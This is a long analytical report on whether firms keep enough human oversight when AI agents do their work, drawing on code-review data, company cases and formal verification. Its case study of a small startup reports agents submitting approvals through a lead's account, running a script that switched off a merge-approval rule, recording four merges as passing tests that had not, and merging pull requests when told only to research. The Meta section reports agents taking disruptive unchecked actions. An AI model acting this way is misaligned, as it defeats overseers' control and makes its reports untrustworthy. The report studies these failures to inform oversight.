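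Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, analysed 578,815 patients who had major surgery other than heart surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They matched patients on health, operation and hospital, then compared how many died within 30 days or had a major complication. The adjusted rate was 5.06% when the anaesthesiologist covered an average of one to two operations at a time, 5.25% for two to three, and 5.75% for three to four.

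The difference between 5.06% and 5.75% is one more patient harmed in every 145. Most of it appears in the last step, as one would expect if the danger comes from two patients needing the doctor at the same moment. Two operations make one pair that can clash, three make three, and four make six.

These patients were not assigned at random, and matching corrects only for differences that appear in the records. Hospitals may have had each anaesthesiologist cover more patients on days when other staff were also short, which would exaggerate the harm from wide coverage. Schedulers may also have given the widest coverage to the simplest cases, which would hide some of the harm.

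If the whole difference did come from coverage, having each anaesthesiologist cover 3.5 operations at a time instead of 1.5 would save about 1,140 hours of their time over 1,000 three-hour operations. About seven more patients would die or suffer a major complication, or one for every 165 hours saved. The hospital keeps the savings while patients bear most of the harm, so a ratio that suits the hospital could still be too high for society as a whole.

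A study of surgeons who performed overlapping operations found no clear harm on average. *Association of Overlapping Surgery With Perioperative Outcomes* (Sun et al., 2019) compared 8,224 operations that overlapped another by the same surgeon with about 58,000 that did not. In-hospital deaths were 1.9% with overlap and 1.6% without, and complications were 12.8% and 11.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results were compatible with an increase in deaths of up to 0.7 percentage points, so they don't establish that overlapping is safe. Overlapping operations took half an hour longer, and high-risk patients did significantly worse when their operations overlapped. A wide span may be tolerable for routine cases and dangerous for difficult ones, in which case an average over both would be little help in setting a limit.

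### What carries over to agents

A span of control that is safe for someone supervising people could be too wide or too narrow for someone supervising agents. In the operating theatre, a trained person watches each patient and calls the doctor when something looks wrong. In most jobs, employees reread their own work and warn colleagues who are about to make a mistake, all before a supervisor sees anything. After a bad error, they are usually more careful.

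Suppose the clerks in an insurance office process 2,000 claims a day and make a mistake in 4% of them, or 80 claims. If they and their colleagues catch three quarters of those mistakes, supervisors have 20 left to find. Agents that make mistakes at the same rate but catch none of them would leave all 80. Their error rate would have to fall to 1% to leave supervisors with only 20, even though agents and clerks would score the same on a test of first attempts.

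Other differences make it easier to supervise a large number of agents than a large number of people. A manager who gives 12 people half an hour of feedback each per week spends six hours on it. Agents don't need encouragement or career advice, and a single correction can reach every copy of an agent. Where the work is simple and a reliable test exists, somebody who would struggle to manage 12 employees might supervise hundreds of agents without much risk.

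Bloom and colleagues' distinction between access to information and ease of communication is still useful here. A firm can give its agents better records to search, so that they settle more cases correctly by themselves and send fewer requests to a person. Or it can give them a faster way to ask. That makes each request quicker to handle, but it may also tempt the firm to run weaker agents that ask more often, in which case the supervisor saves no time.

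Firms could also copy the method of the anaesthesia study by recording how much each reviewer was covering when a piece of work came through, and later comparing the rates of undetected error across workloads. A firm that runs agents already has most of the timestamps this requires. Unlike the hospitals, it can also vary reviewers' workloads at random on low-risk work to find the point at which they start to miss more errors.

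## How firms that use agents check their work

In software firms, programmers propose, review and accept changes to a program through a shared system that records who approved each change and when. As agents write more of the code, these records are the best available evidence of whether people still check it, although they are much better evidence that someone approved a change than of how carefully that person read it.

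### From proposal to merge

A programmer who wants to change a shared program edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the edits into the main version. A reviewer sees every line added or removed, comments, and either asks for changes or approves. Automated tests also run on the new code. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, lets a firm block a merge until the tests pass and someone other than the author approves it. If a merged change causes trouble, the firm can revert it, which restores the earlier code.

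Agents can now write code changes and submit them for review. In March 2026 they opened 17 million pull requests on GitHub, according to notes for the podcast AI & I, and people still quoted that figure as the monthly total in June. By September the count was 110 million, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). In March, agents' share of all pull requests was 17%.

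These totals include hobby projects and proposals that nobody accepted, and they are less alarming than they sound. Spending six minutes on each of 110 million pull requests would take 11 million hours, or a month of full-time work for about 69,000 people. The world has tens of millions of programmers, so if reviewers are short of time, either the work must be unevenly spread or a proper check must take far longer than six minutes.

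### Longer queues for review

Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* found signs of such a shortage inside firms. Faros AI, which sells software that measures engineering teams, used two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI tool use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the median time a pull request spent in review was 441.5% longer, and the median wait before anyone began reviewing was 156.6% longer. Teams also merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review.

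The fivefold increase in review time that Faros AI reported is in how long tasks were marked as under review. Much of that time may be waiting, so the work of reviewing may have grown by much less. In the simplest queueing model, a reviewer who goes from being busy 50% of the time to about 91% takes more than five times as long to return each review, although the amount of work has grown by only about 80%. An 80% increase is still large, and it would leave the reviewer little time for anything else.

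The rise in unreviewed merges is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 14% of merges went unreviewed before, a 31.3% increase in that share would bring it to about 18%. If the figure is instead for the number of unreviewed merges, part of the increase reflects more merging overall, since merges per developer rose by 16.2%.

The comparison is also observational. Teams generally used more AI over time, so anything else that changed over those two years, including cuts to staff, could have contributed to the results. Faros AI published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which leaves out those that stayed the same. Some of its figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports 57.9% more incidents a month and 16.2% more merges per developer, which would imply about 36% more incidents per merge in teams of constant size, but it puts that increase at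 242.7%. The two incident measures probably come from different sets of teams, and the larger figure needs caution.

Agents working without human initiation opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros AI's data. GitHub's figure of over 40% counts any pull request that began with an agent's draft, so the two figures measure different things. Faros AI mostly observed developers writing code with AI tools and then asking colleagues to review it. A firm that also replaced its developers would lose the person who sees the code before the reviewer does.

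### Whether a second person looks

Human review of agents' work seems to have become more common in public projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked GitHub pull requests in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, the steady rate for code written by people. Developers may have merged agents' work unchecked while it was new to them, then returned to their usual habits.

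The person who reviewed an agent's code was often the one who had asked for it. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, whereas no one but the author read 21.5% of human pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code had a higher rate of independent review than human code if they counted this developer as a reviewer, but a lower rate if they counted the developer as the author.

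Both ways of counting are defensible, but they measure different things. Reading the agent's code is a real check because the developer didn't write it, but the developer did decide what the agent should build and is unlikely to notice if that decision was wrong. When a colleague reviews a programmer's change, two people have thought about it, whereas only one has when a developer alone reviews an agent's change. A firm that drops the second reviewer because "a human has checked it" therefore halves the number of people who understand the change, even if its records show a review every time.

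Even when people review agents' work, the review can be light. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) covers 9,427 agent pull requests that developers had opened by August 2025 and since closed. On average, developers accepted 74.1% without modifying the code, and only 1,501 of the 6,819 merged pull requests, or 22%, had any review comments. This pattern could result from either good code or careless review. The least involved contributors to a project were the most likely to merge agents' code without running automated tests.

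Some reviews do not appear in these records. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes Delta, a tool from the software company Zed in which developers review and merge code during a conversation with the agent, without opening a pull request. Even where a pull request exists, a developer may have already read the code carefully in such a conversation. Treude and Baltes point out that Faros AI's count of unreviewed merges could therefore keep rising even if people reviewed every change. The same problem affects the studies of public projects, so a missing review in the data is only weak evidence that nobody reviewed the code.

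### How well agents' code lasts

If people were reviewing agents' work too lightly, more of it should fail after it is merged. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *Not All Agents Are Equal* with 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of the 37,623, and people opened the other 4,027 in projects that also received agents' work.

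| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |

Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. The other three agents' rates were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Agents' code also contained fewer signs of weak security. An automated search found at least one suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were nearly ten times as long as people's, so each one had more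 lines where a suspicious pattern could appear.

These results are evidence against the idea that agents were filling projects with bad code. They are less reassuring about oversight, because the revert rates cover only merged code. Projects merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests, so somebody had to deal with 2.3 proposals for every one accepted, compared with 1.3 for people and 1.2 for Codex. Part of Copilot's higher figure may come from developers who were only trying it out, as Cynthia and colleagues saw in their data. But part of it is probably reviewers' work, which a comparison of merged code leaves out.

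Codex had the fewest recorded reviews, covering 5.4% of its pull requests compared with 51.2% for Copilot, yet it had the best results afterwards. Developers may have given Codex easier tasks, or checked its code before opening the pull request. Kraishan could not randomly assign tasks to agents, so the comparison cannot separate the quality of an agent's code from the difficulty of its tasks. The measure of reverts is also rough, because it relies on the descriptions that developers attach to later changes to the same file. It misses repairs that the descriptions don't mention and may pick up reverts of something else. All five products have since moved to stronger models.

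### Approvals that an agent submitted

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how a code change can be recorded as approved without anybody having decided to accept it. Manji is the technical lead of a three-engineer team at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds software for analysing borrowers' finances. The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, at least 657 of which involved agents. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions.

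From 3 October, GitHub enforced a rule that every change to the main version needed a passing test and an approval from somebody other than its author. Excluding a bot's routine updates, there were 263 merges, and all of them satisfied the rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came through Manji's account, and an agent had submitted it. Of those 71 changes, 57 also showed signs of an agent's work.

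Manji had sometimes made the decision and asked an agent to pass it on, and had sometimes left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which. The 71 approvals therefore do not prove that 71 changes went unread. However, an auditor would see 71 decisions by the technical lead and could not tell how many the lead had actually made.

The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so he could not confirm from the records that a person made those decisions either. One of the engineers told Manji that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve, and would "usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff is the list of changed lines).

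Reading every line would have been impossible. The company was merging about 123 changes a week, and Manji's example of a typical change approved by the engineers had 922 changed lines. If all the changes were around 900 lines and a person could read and understand 500 lines an hour, reading them would take about 220 hours a week. Three people working 40 hours each have 120 hours in total, and they had other work to do.

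Both engineers said that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real financial data. One found a test that had passed in the automated system but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. Re-approving code that had not changed since its last approval took almost no effort and added little, but a count of approvals includes it on equal terms with an approval based on outside testing.

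The agents could also get around the controls, because they worked through accounts with broad permissions. During a declared emergency, for a few days before 3 October, agents ran a script that switched off the approval rule before each merge and restored it afterwards. The script once recorded four merges as having passed their tests when they had not. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji wrote 45 standing corrections after incidents like these. A mechanism fully enforced only three of them, and 35 were text that an agent might never read.

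The study covers one very small company, and its author ran the company's agents. The main finding should still apply wherever agents share people's accounts, because GitHub's records then look the same whether a person or an agent made the decision. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. That would show who approved a change, but not how carefully they had read it.

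### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Developers also check an agent while it works, before it opens a pull request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

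Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, while the most experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve every step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible because, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission, so the approvals that experienced users give up may have provided little oversight. Within Anthropic, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

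The same numbers are consistent with a loss of scrutiny. Experienced users let about 91 turns in 100 run without interruption, and they let the agent work without step-by-step approval in many more of their sessions than less experienced users did. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported the results under a heading saying that these users "don't intervene much more often". Not all interruptions are a form of oversight, either. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, and in 17% they stopped the agent for being slow, stuck or excessive. If that mix also holds for experienced users, they interrupted only about three turns in 100 to give a correction or missing context. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions even if their vigilance had not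 changed.

An interruption rate does not show whether people interrupt at the right moments. If ten turns in 100 go wrong, a user who interrupts nine turns could be stopping nine errors or none. Researchers would need an independent judgement of which turns contained a serious error, and could then compare the share of those errors that new and experienced users stopped on tasks of similar difficulty. They should also follow the same people over time, because people who stay for 750 sessions are likely to be the ones the agent works well for. If the share of errors stopped rose with experience, that would support Anthropic's reading; if it fell, that would mean scrutiny had declined. Anthropic could do much of this with the sessions it already has, and planting a few known errors in harmless tasks would give clearer evidence.

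### Work that can be compared with an original

Two large rewrites in 2026 show how much one engineer can oversee when errors are easy to find. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how Claude rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the rewrite took 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer drove most of that work, with a team in support, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* in the newsletter Engineer's Codex.

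At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 134 working days to read 535,000 lines and 200 to read 800,000. Neither engineer could have read all the code in the time available, so confidence in the result had to come mainly from something other than reading it.

A rewrite of an existing program is unusually easy to check automatically because the old program shows what the new one should do. An engineer can give both the same input and compare the results, and many of the old tests still apply. People then only need to review the differences. The comparison covers only the inputs that somebody tries, and it preserves the original's mistakes. It also does little to show whether the new code is secure or whether the staff understand it well enough to repair it. A new feature has no original to compare against, so somebody has to decide the right result before a test can check for it.

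### Beyond software

Evidence from other sectors is much thinner. Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers built. Almost half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, where a mistake may be hardest to find. These figures are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes detected a person who was not there. But it could not detect whether somebody checked the finished work later.

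Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. If that held for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a supervisor who approved only the irreversible ones would make eight decisions a day. This could save a lot of attention, provided the firm knows which actions cannot be undone. At PocketOS, whether an action could be undone depended on which channel the agent used.

Firms can also reduce the work of oversight by limiting what their agents do. A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited by Anthropic, found that agents in regular use tended to be simple and to work under human supervision. Such agents are easier to oversee, but they replace fewer people. Anthropic calls it an open question whether other fields will adopt agents as software has. Programmers can at least run an agent's code to see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance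 the effort of checking an agent's work could slow the growth of trust.

### Whether the load falls with headcount

This evidence shows how the oversight load responds to output, but it doesn't directly test the premise that the load falls more slowly than headcount. Nobody tracked a firm's reviewing through a round of staff cuts, and Bashi AI was building a new product, so it had no earlier workforce to replace.

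The work of reviewing ordinary changes seems to grow with the number of changes. Manji asked the two engineers in the study whether reviewing an agent's pull request took the same effort as reviewing a colleague's, and they rated their agreement at three and four out of five. Merges rose from 45 to 129 a week during the study. If each merge needed the same effort, the reviewing work nearly tripled while the team stayed the same size. At least one of the engineers left the line-by-line reading to agents. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours, although other changes to the process contributed to that.

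Rewrites are the clearest exception. In the example based on Xu and colleagues' model, the load falls as fast as headcount only if checking and redoing a piece of work takes about 7% as long as doing it by hand. The engineer behind GitHub's rewrite estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that means five people for 18 months, the project would have taken 90 person-months by hand. One engineer's three and a half months is about 4% of that, which is below the 7% threshold even if every hour went on oversight. Counting a second full-time engineer from the supporting team would raise the figure to about 8%, slightly over the threshold.

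A firm can also reduce the load on reviewers by accepting less work from agents. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about pull requests and agents, many of them from vendors. Thirty-five mentioned that reviewers could not keep up, and the most common response projects had adopted was restricting who could submit code. Ladybird, a web browser project, now accepts changes only from its own maintainers. A volunteer project loses some help this way, but the step is harder for a firm, which gives up output it is paying for when it limits its own agents.

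The premise therefore seems to hold for new features and other work where someone must judge what the right result is, but not for work that a firm can check automatically against a trusted original. Most firms do both kinds of work. A firm that sets its staffing by how smoothly a rewrite went could have far too few reviewers for its next new product.

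## What happened after firms cut staff for AI

Several large companies have cut staff for AI, or planned to, and some later changed course publicly. A firm may change course because it has too few people to do the work or because customers dislike the service, which are problems of production and service quality. A reversal points to a lack of oversight capacity only if the firm had too few people to monitor the AI or correct its work.

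### Three customer-service departments

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats. The company estimated that the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost in these decisions and that the result was "lower quality" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person.

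Klarna then tested a group of remote workers who could log in when they chose. People often describe this as rehiring, but Klarna hoped the group would eventually replace the few thousand agents it employed through contractors, and it kept the chatbot. By November 2025, CX Dive reported, Siemiatkowski said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. So Klarna was giving the AI more work while it recruited people to improve the service.

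"Lower quality" could mean anything from a tiresome conversation to a wrong answer about a debt. Only wrong answers that nobody caught would be a failure of monitoring. Siemiatkowski's remedy, which is to let any customer who asks speak to a person, does little for customers who believe a wrong answer. Klarna's case is therefore mainly about service quality.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia ran short of staff to answer calls. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of a new AI voice bot on its enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot, which sorted incoming calls, was reducing the number that staff had to answer. But the union said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime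 and putting team leaders on the phones.

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank let the 45 employees stay and apologised, telling Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It also acknowledged that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

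The 45 roles equalled only about 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff, so a small misjudgement of demand was enough to cause trouble. Nobody reported that the bot's mistakes were going unnoticed. But a team leader who is answering calls has less time to check other people's calls, so monitoring can quickly suffer when too few staff are left to do the work. If four of the 13 people left in the insurance office had to process claims, daily checking time there would fall from 104 hours to 72.

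Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, reported a much larger cut as a success. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in September 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because agents now did much of the work. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected employees into other jobs. This is a serious counterexample to the idea that such cuts always fail, although Salesforce has an interest in making its own product look good. The reported success also doesn't show whether oversight was adequate, because a firm can report lower costs whether it catches the agents' errors or doesn't look for them.

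### Ford's automated quality checks

Ford lacked people who could find and correct errors, although its systems were automated quality checks rather than agents. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes assembly-line cameras that check hose and electrical connections and alert an operator, who makes the repair. Ford had also tried feeding its design requirements into AI. Charles Poon, a vice president of engineering, admitted that the company had "mistakenly" expected this to produce a high-quality product, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also reports that many of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge.

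Accounts differ on how many engineers returned to Ford, and when. In an article on 25 June, Ford (2026) said it had hired "roughly 300 veteran engineers". In a statement a week later, quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company put the number at more than 350 and said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Rogelberg reported that the hiring took three years and drew on former employees and suppliers' staff. The safest reading is that Ford added between 300 and somewhat over 350 specialists from about 2023 to 2026, and that only some of them were returning. Ford did not say it had dismissed any of them to make way for AI.

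Before plans reach a factory, the specialists run compulsory weekly design reviews to look for parts that might fail. They also reprogram the AI tools and train younger engineers. Ford keeps them free of daily production schedules, which protects their time for checking, a protection the bank's team leaders did not have.

Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality, with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than the year before. The specialists were not the only reason for the improvement, because Ford had also merged its engineering, manufacturing and supply teams under one leader, replaced about two thirds of the senior managers in that part of the company and tested its software much more heavily. The largest improvement was in infotainment, which Ford attributed to better software.

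Even a small share of the improvement could have paid for the specialists. If each costs $200,000 a year, 350 of them would cost $70 million a year, about 1.5% of the $4.8 billion a year that recalls were costing Ford by mid-2024.

### Meta's cancelled second round

Meta came closest to testing the whole argument about oversight capacity. In January 2026 its leaders drew up Project OT, a plan for AI agents to do much of the daily work of thousands of employees while smaller groups of staff supervised the agents, according to Reuters's *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported that an internal presentation proposed teams of three to five people for work previously done by 10 to 20. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* (2026) added that unit heads would oversee 30 to 50 people each. Meta confirmed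 the 60% figure but said it came from scenarios for certain teams and was never a company-wide target.

Meta planned two rounds of job cuts. On 19 May, Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the second, due in November. The next day, Meta went ahead with the first, cutting about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its staff. It moved another 7,000 people into AI-related roles and did not reverse the job cuts.

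Its agents were already causing trouble before anyone left in May. An internal post in April complained that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". The Next Web gives four changes from a year earlier:

| Measure at Meta | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
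| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time spent dealing with those incidents | +70% |

If the figures cover similar periods, incidents rose much more slowly than code changes, so each change may have become less likely to cause an incident. Meta still had more incidents to fix, and each took about a fifth longer to deal with. Code changes also grew far faster than useful features, so reviewers had more than twice as many changes to read per feature delivered.

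Suppose a team of 100 had spent a tenth of its time on incidents, the equivalent of 10 full-time people. A 70% increase would raise that to 17. If Meta had then cut the team by 60% and the incidents had continued at that rate, they would have taken up over 40% of the remaining staff's time. Meta stopped before finding out whether this predicted shortage would happen.

Monitoring and correction were both under strain at Meta before the job cuts, so the cuts cannot have caused those problems. The company's experience is better evidence that agents can add to the oversight load while a firm still has its full staff. It is unclear whether this load influenced Zuckerberg's decision. Reuters could not establish the reason, and by then employees were in revolt and some investors were questioning what Meta had gained from its spending. Zuckerberg later said, in remarks reported by The Jerusalem Post,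 that the development of agents had not accelerated as expected, which is a complaint about their capabilities.

### What the surveys count

Surveys cover many more firms than these cases, but they collect managers' opinions about job cuts and do not measure errors. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) provides the figure most relevant to oversight, reporting that 54.6% of companies felt the layoffs "weren't worth it" because the technology "required more human oversight than originally anticipated". Careerminds, which sells support for dismissed workers, surveyed 600 human-resources professionals in February 2026 who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months.

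That sentence combines two opinions, and it fits poorly with other answers in the survey. Only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved, while 66.1% said automation had successfully replaced some of the roles and 21.4% said it had replaced them all without trouble. Careerminds lists the 54.6% among the reasons layoffs fell short of expectations. If it asked that question only of the 78% who reported less than full success, the figure represents about 43% of the firms that had cut jobs for AI.

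Even at face value, the 54.6% is evidence that oversight took more work than planned. It doesn't measure how often oversight failed. A manager who complains of "babysitting the technology" works at a firm where somebody is watching it, and a firm whose AI made errors that nobody noticed would have no reason to choose that answer.

HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports similar research, apparently by the recruitment company Robert Half. Among employers that had reversed AI-related cuts, 38% said that AI had needed more human oversight and quality control than expected. The same share cited rising demand, and the other six reasons were each cited by 33% to 37%. The percentages add up to 289, so employers chose nearly three reasons on average. The answers are spread too evenly to show that oversight was the main reason.

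The surveys also differ on how common rehiring is. In the Careerminds survey, about 68% of companies that had made AI-led layoffs had since rehired for at least a quarter of the roles. In a survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, only 32% of organisations that had cut jobs in the hope of AI savings had rehired anyone, according to HRTechEdge. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of firm, and people who have had to undo a layoff may be more willing to answer questions about it. All three sponsors sell services that a manager worried about a botched layoff might buy.

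The research company Gartner studied which firms gained most from AI. Fortune (2026) reported that these firms used it to make their staff more productive rather than to replace them. This is weak evidence that cutting jobs was a mistake, because firms that were already doing well may have had less need to cut them. The study did not cover undetected errors.

Survey results also depend on what respondents mean by a layoff "because of AI". A firm can cut jobs because AI does the work, because managers hope it soon will, or because the firm needs money to invest in AI. Meta's May cut was at least partly to fund investment, since the company had forecast capital spending of up to $135 billion for the year, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). The Finance Sector Union accused the Commonwealth Bank of using AI as a cover for ordinary cost-cutting. Hiring can be misdescribed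 too, and some reports wrongly presented three years of hiring and promotion at Ford as the return of workers whom AI had displaced.

### How much checking leaves with the staff

The argument's first premise, that departing staff checked and corrected work as well as producing it, is very likely true of engineering. Ford needed experienced people to find faults that its automated systems missed, but it had already lost many of those people. Software engineers also review colleagues' work as an ordinary part of the job. For some staff, checking is the whole job, as it was for those who assessed privacy and societal risks at Meta. The company planned in 2025 to replace them with AI, according to *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025).

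The premise is weaker for call centres, where each employee mostly deals with customers alone. A firm that dismisses 100 of them loses a lot of production but perhaps little checking of other people's work, provided the team leaders stay and still have time to supervise. The firm does lose some checking, because employees also catch their own mistakes.

In the Careerminds survey, 32.9% of respondents said their firm had lost critical skills and expertise through layoffs, and 28.1% said the remaining staff could not fill the gap. These figures are more relevant to the premise than the one about oversight, but critical skills include doing the work as well as checking it. None of the firms described here has published how many hours its former staff spent finding and correcting errors. The premise therefore holds in a modest form. Firms usually lose some capacity to check work when they cut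 staff, and the amount varies widely between jobs.

### How firms find out and what recovery costs

Some firms notice that they have cut too far. The Commonwealth Bank took a few weeks, because unanswered calls are obvious the same day and the call staff had a union to press their case. Klarna took about 15 months to say publicly that quality had suffered. Ford's problem took years to show in full, since a design fault may not lead to a recall until long after the car is sold, and the company still describes recall costs as a lagging measure of its progress.

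The bank could also reverse its decision easily because the 45 employees were able to stay in their jobs. Once employees have left, a firm has to rehire them or train others. Ford could recruit people with decades of experience from among its former employees and suppliers.

About 31% of respondents to Careerminds' survey said that rehiring had cost more than their firm saved by cutting the roles, 42% said that it had cancelled out the savings, and 27% said that the firm still came out ahead. The report's heading gives the share that lost money as 75%, which is true only if breaking even counts as a loss. These answers suggest that firms can usually recover from the cuts, but that doing so often wipes out the savings.

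All these reversals followed problems that managers could see, such as busy phone lines, dissatisfied customers or a large recall bill. A firm whose agents reject valid insurance claims may get no such warning. Public reversals are therefore a biased sample. They show that firms can correct a visible staff shortage, but they leave out firms whose errors nobody has found or whose customers have absorbed the losses.

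## Whether AI systems can take over the checking

A firm that is short of reviewers can hand some of the checking to software. The argument that firms will cut too many staff has as its fourth premise that automated checks cannot make up for the people who left. How far this is true depends on the type of check. A test or a formal proof compares an agent's work with a written rule, so people still have to choose the rules. An AI reviewer reads the work as a colleague would, but people still have to confirm its findings, act on them and look for what it missed. An AI filter only selects which work people see, and they still have to judge that work.

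### Rules that software can check

A fixed test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Repeating it takes almost no effort, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought of. A formal proof can cover every input of a given kind. Somebody first writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker confirms every step.

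Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. The model may write nonsense, but the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. If this works widely, it breaks the link between verification and human time that Catalini and colleagues assume in their model.

The strongest evidence that AI systems can do the checking on a large scale came in October 2026 from Anthropic and its partner Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to look for crashes. Claude proved that no input up to a set size could make the tested code fail. According to EconoTimes'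 *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Anthropic is developing a way to formally verify existing software with AI, and the Russian news site OpenNET put the project's proofs at about 180 million lines (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). One person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 200 working years to read them, but nobody has to because a proof checker checks them. The project also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, so the automated check did better than the one it replaced.

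### Choosing what to prove

A program can be proven never to crash and still give wrong answers. Software that calculates insurance payments, for example, could pay every customer double. Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Somebody has to decide that the payment amount matters, and then define the correct amount precisely enough for a proof.

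Anthropic and Theorem could reuse decisions that people had already made. The fuzz tests supplied the specifications for the 123 libraries. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. Such a proof comes closer to showing that the program does its job, but few firms have a published standard for their own products. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions.

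AI can write specifications too, but then somebody has to check them. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 use a published method to write programs for simple tasks in a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result had to be. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed other properties, such as that they would finish running, and the method left the results to ordinary tests. A manager who saw only the 99.1% would badly overestimate how much the verifier had checked.

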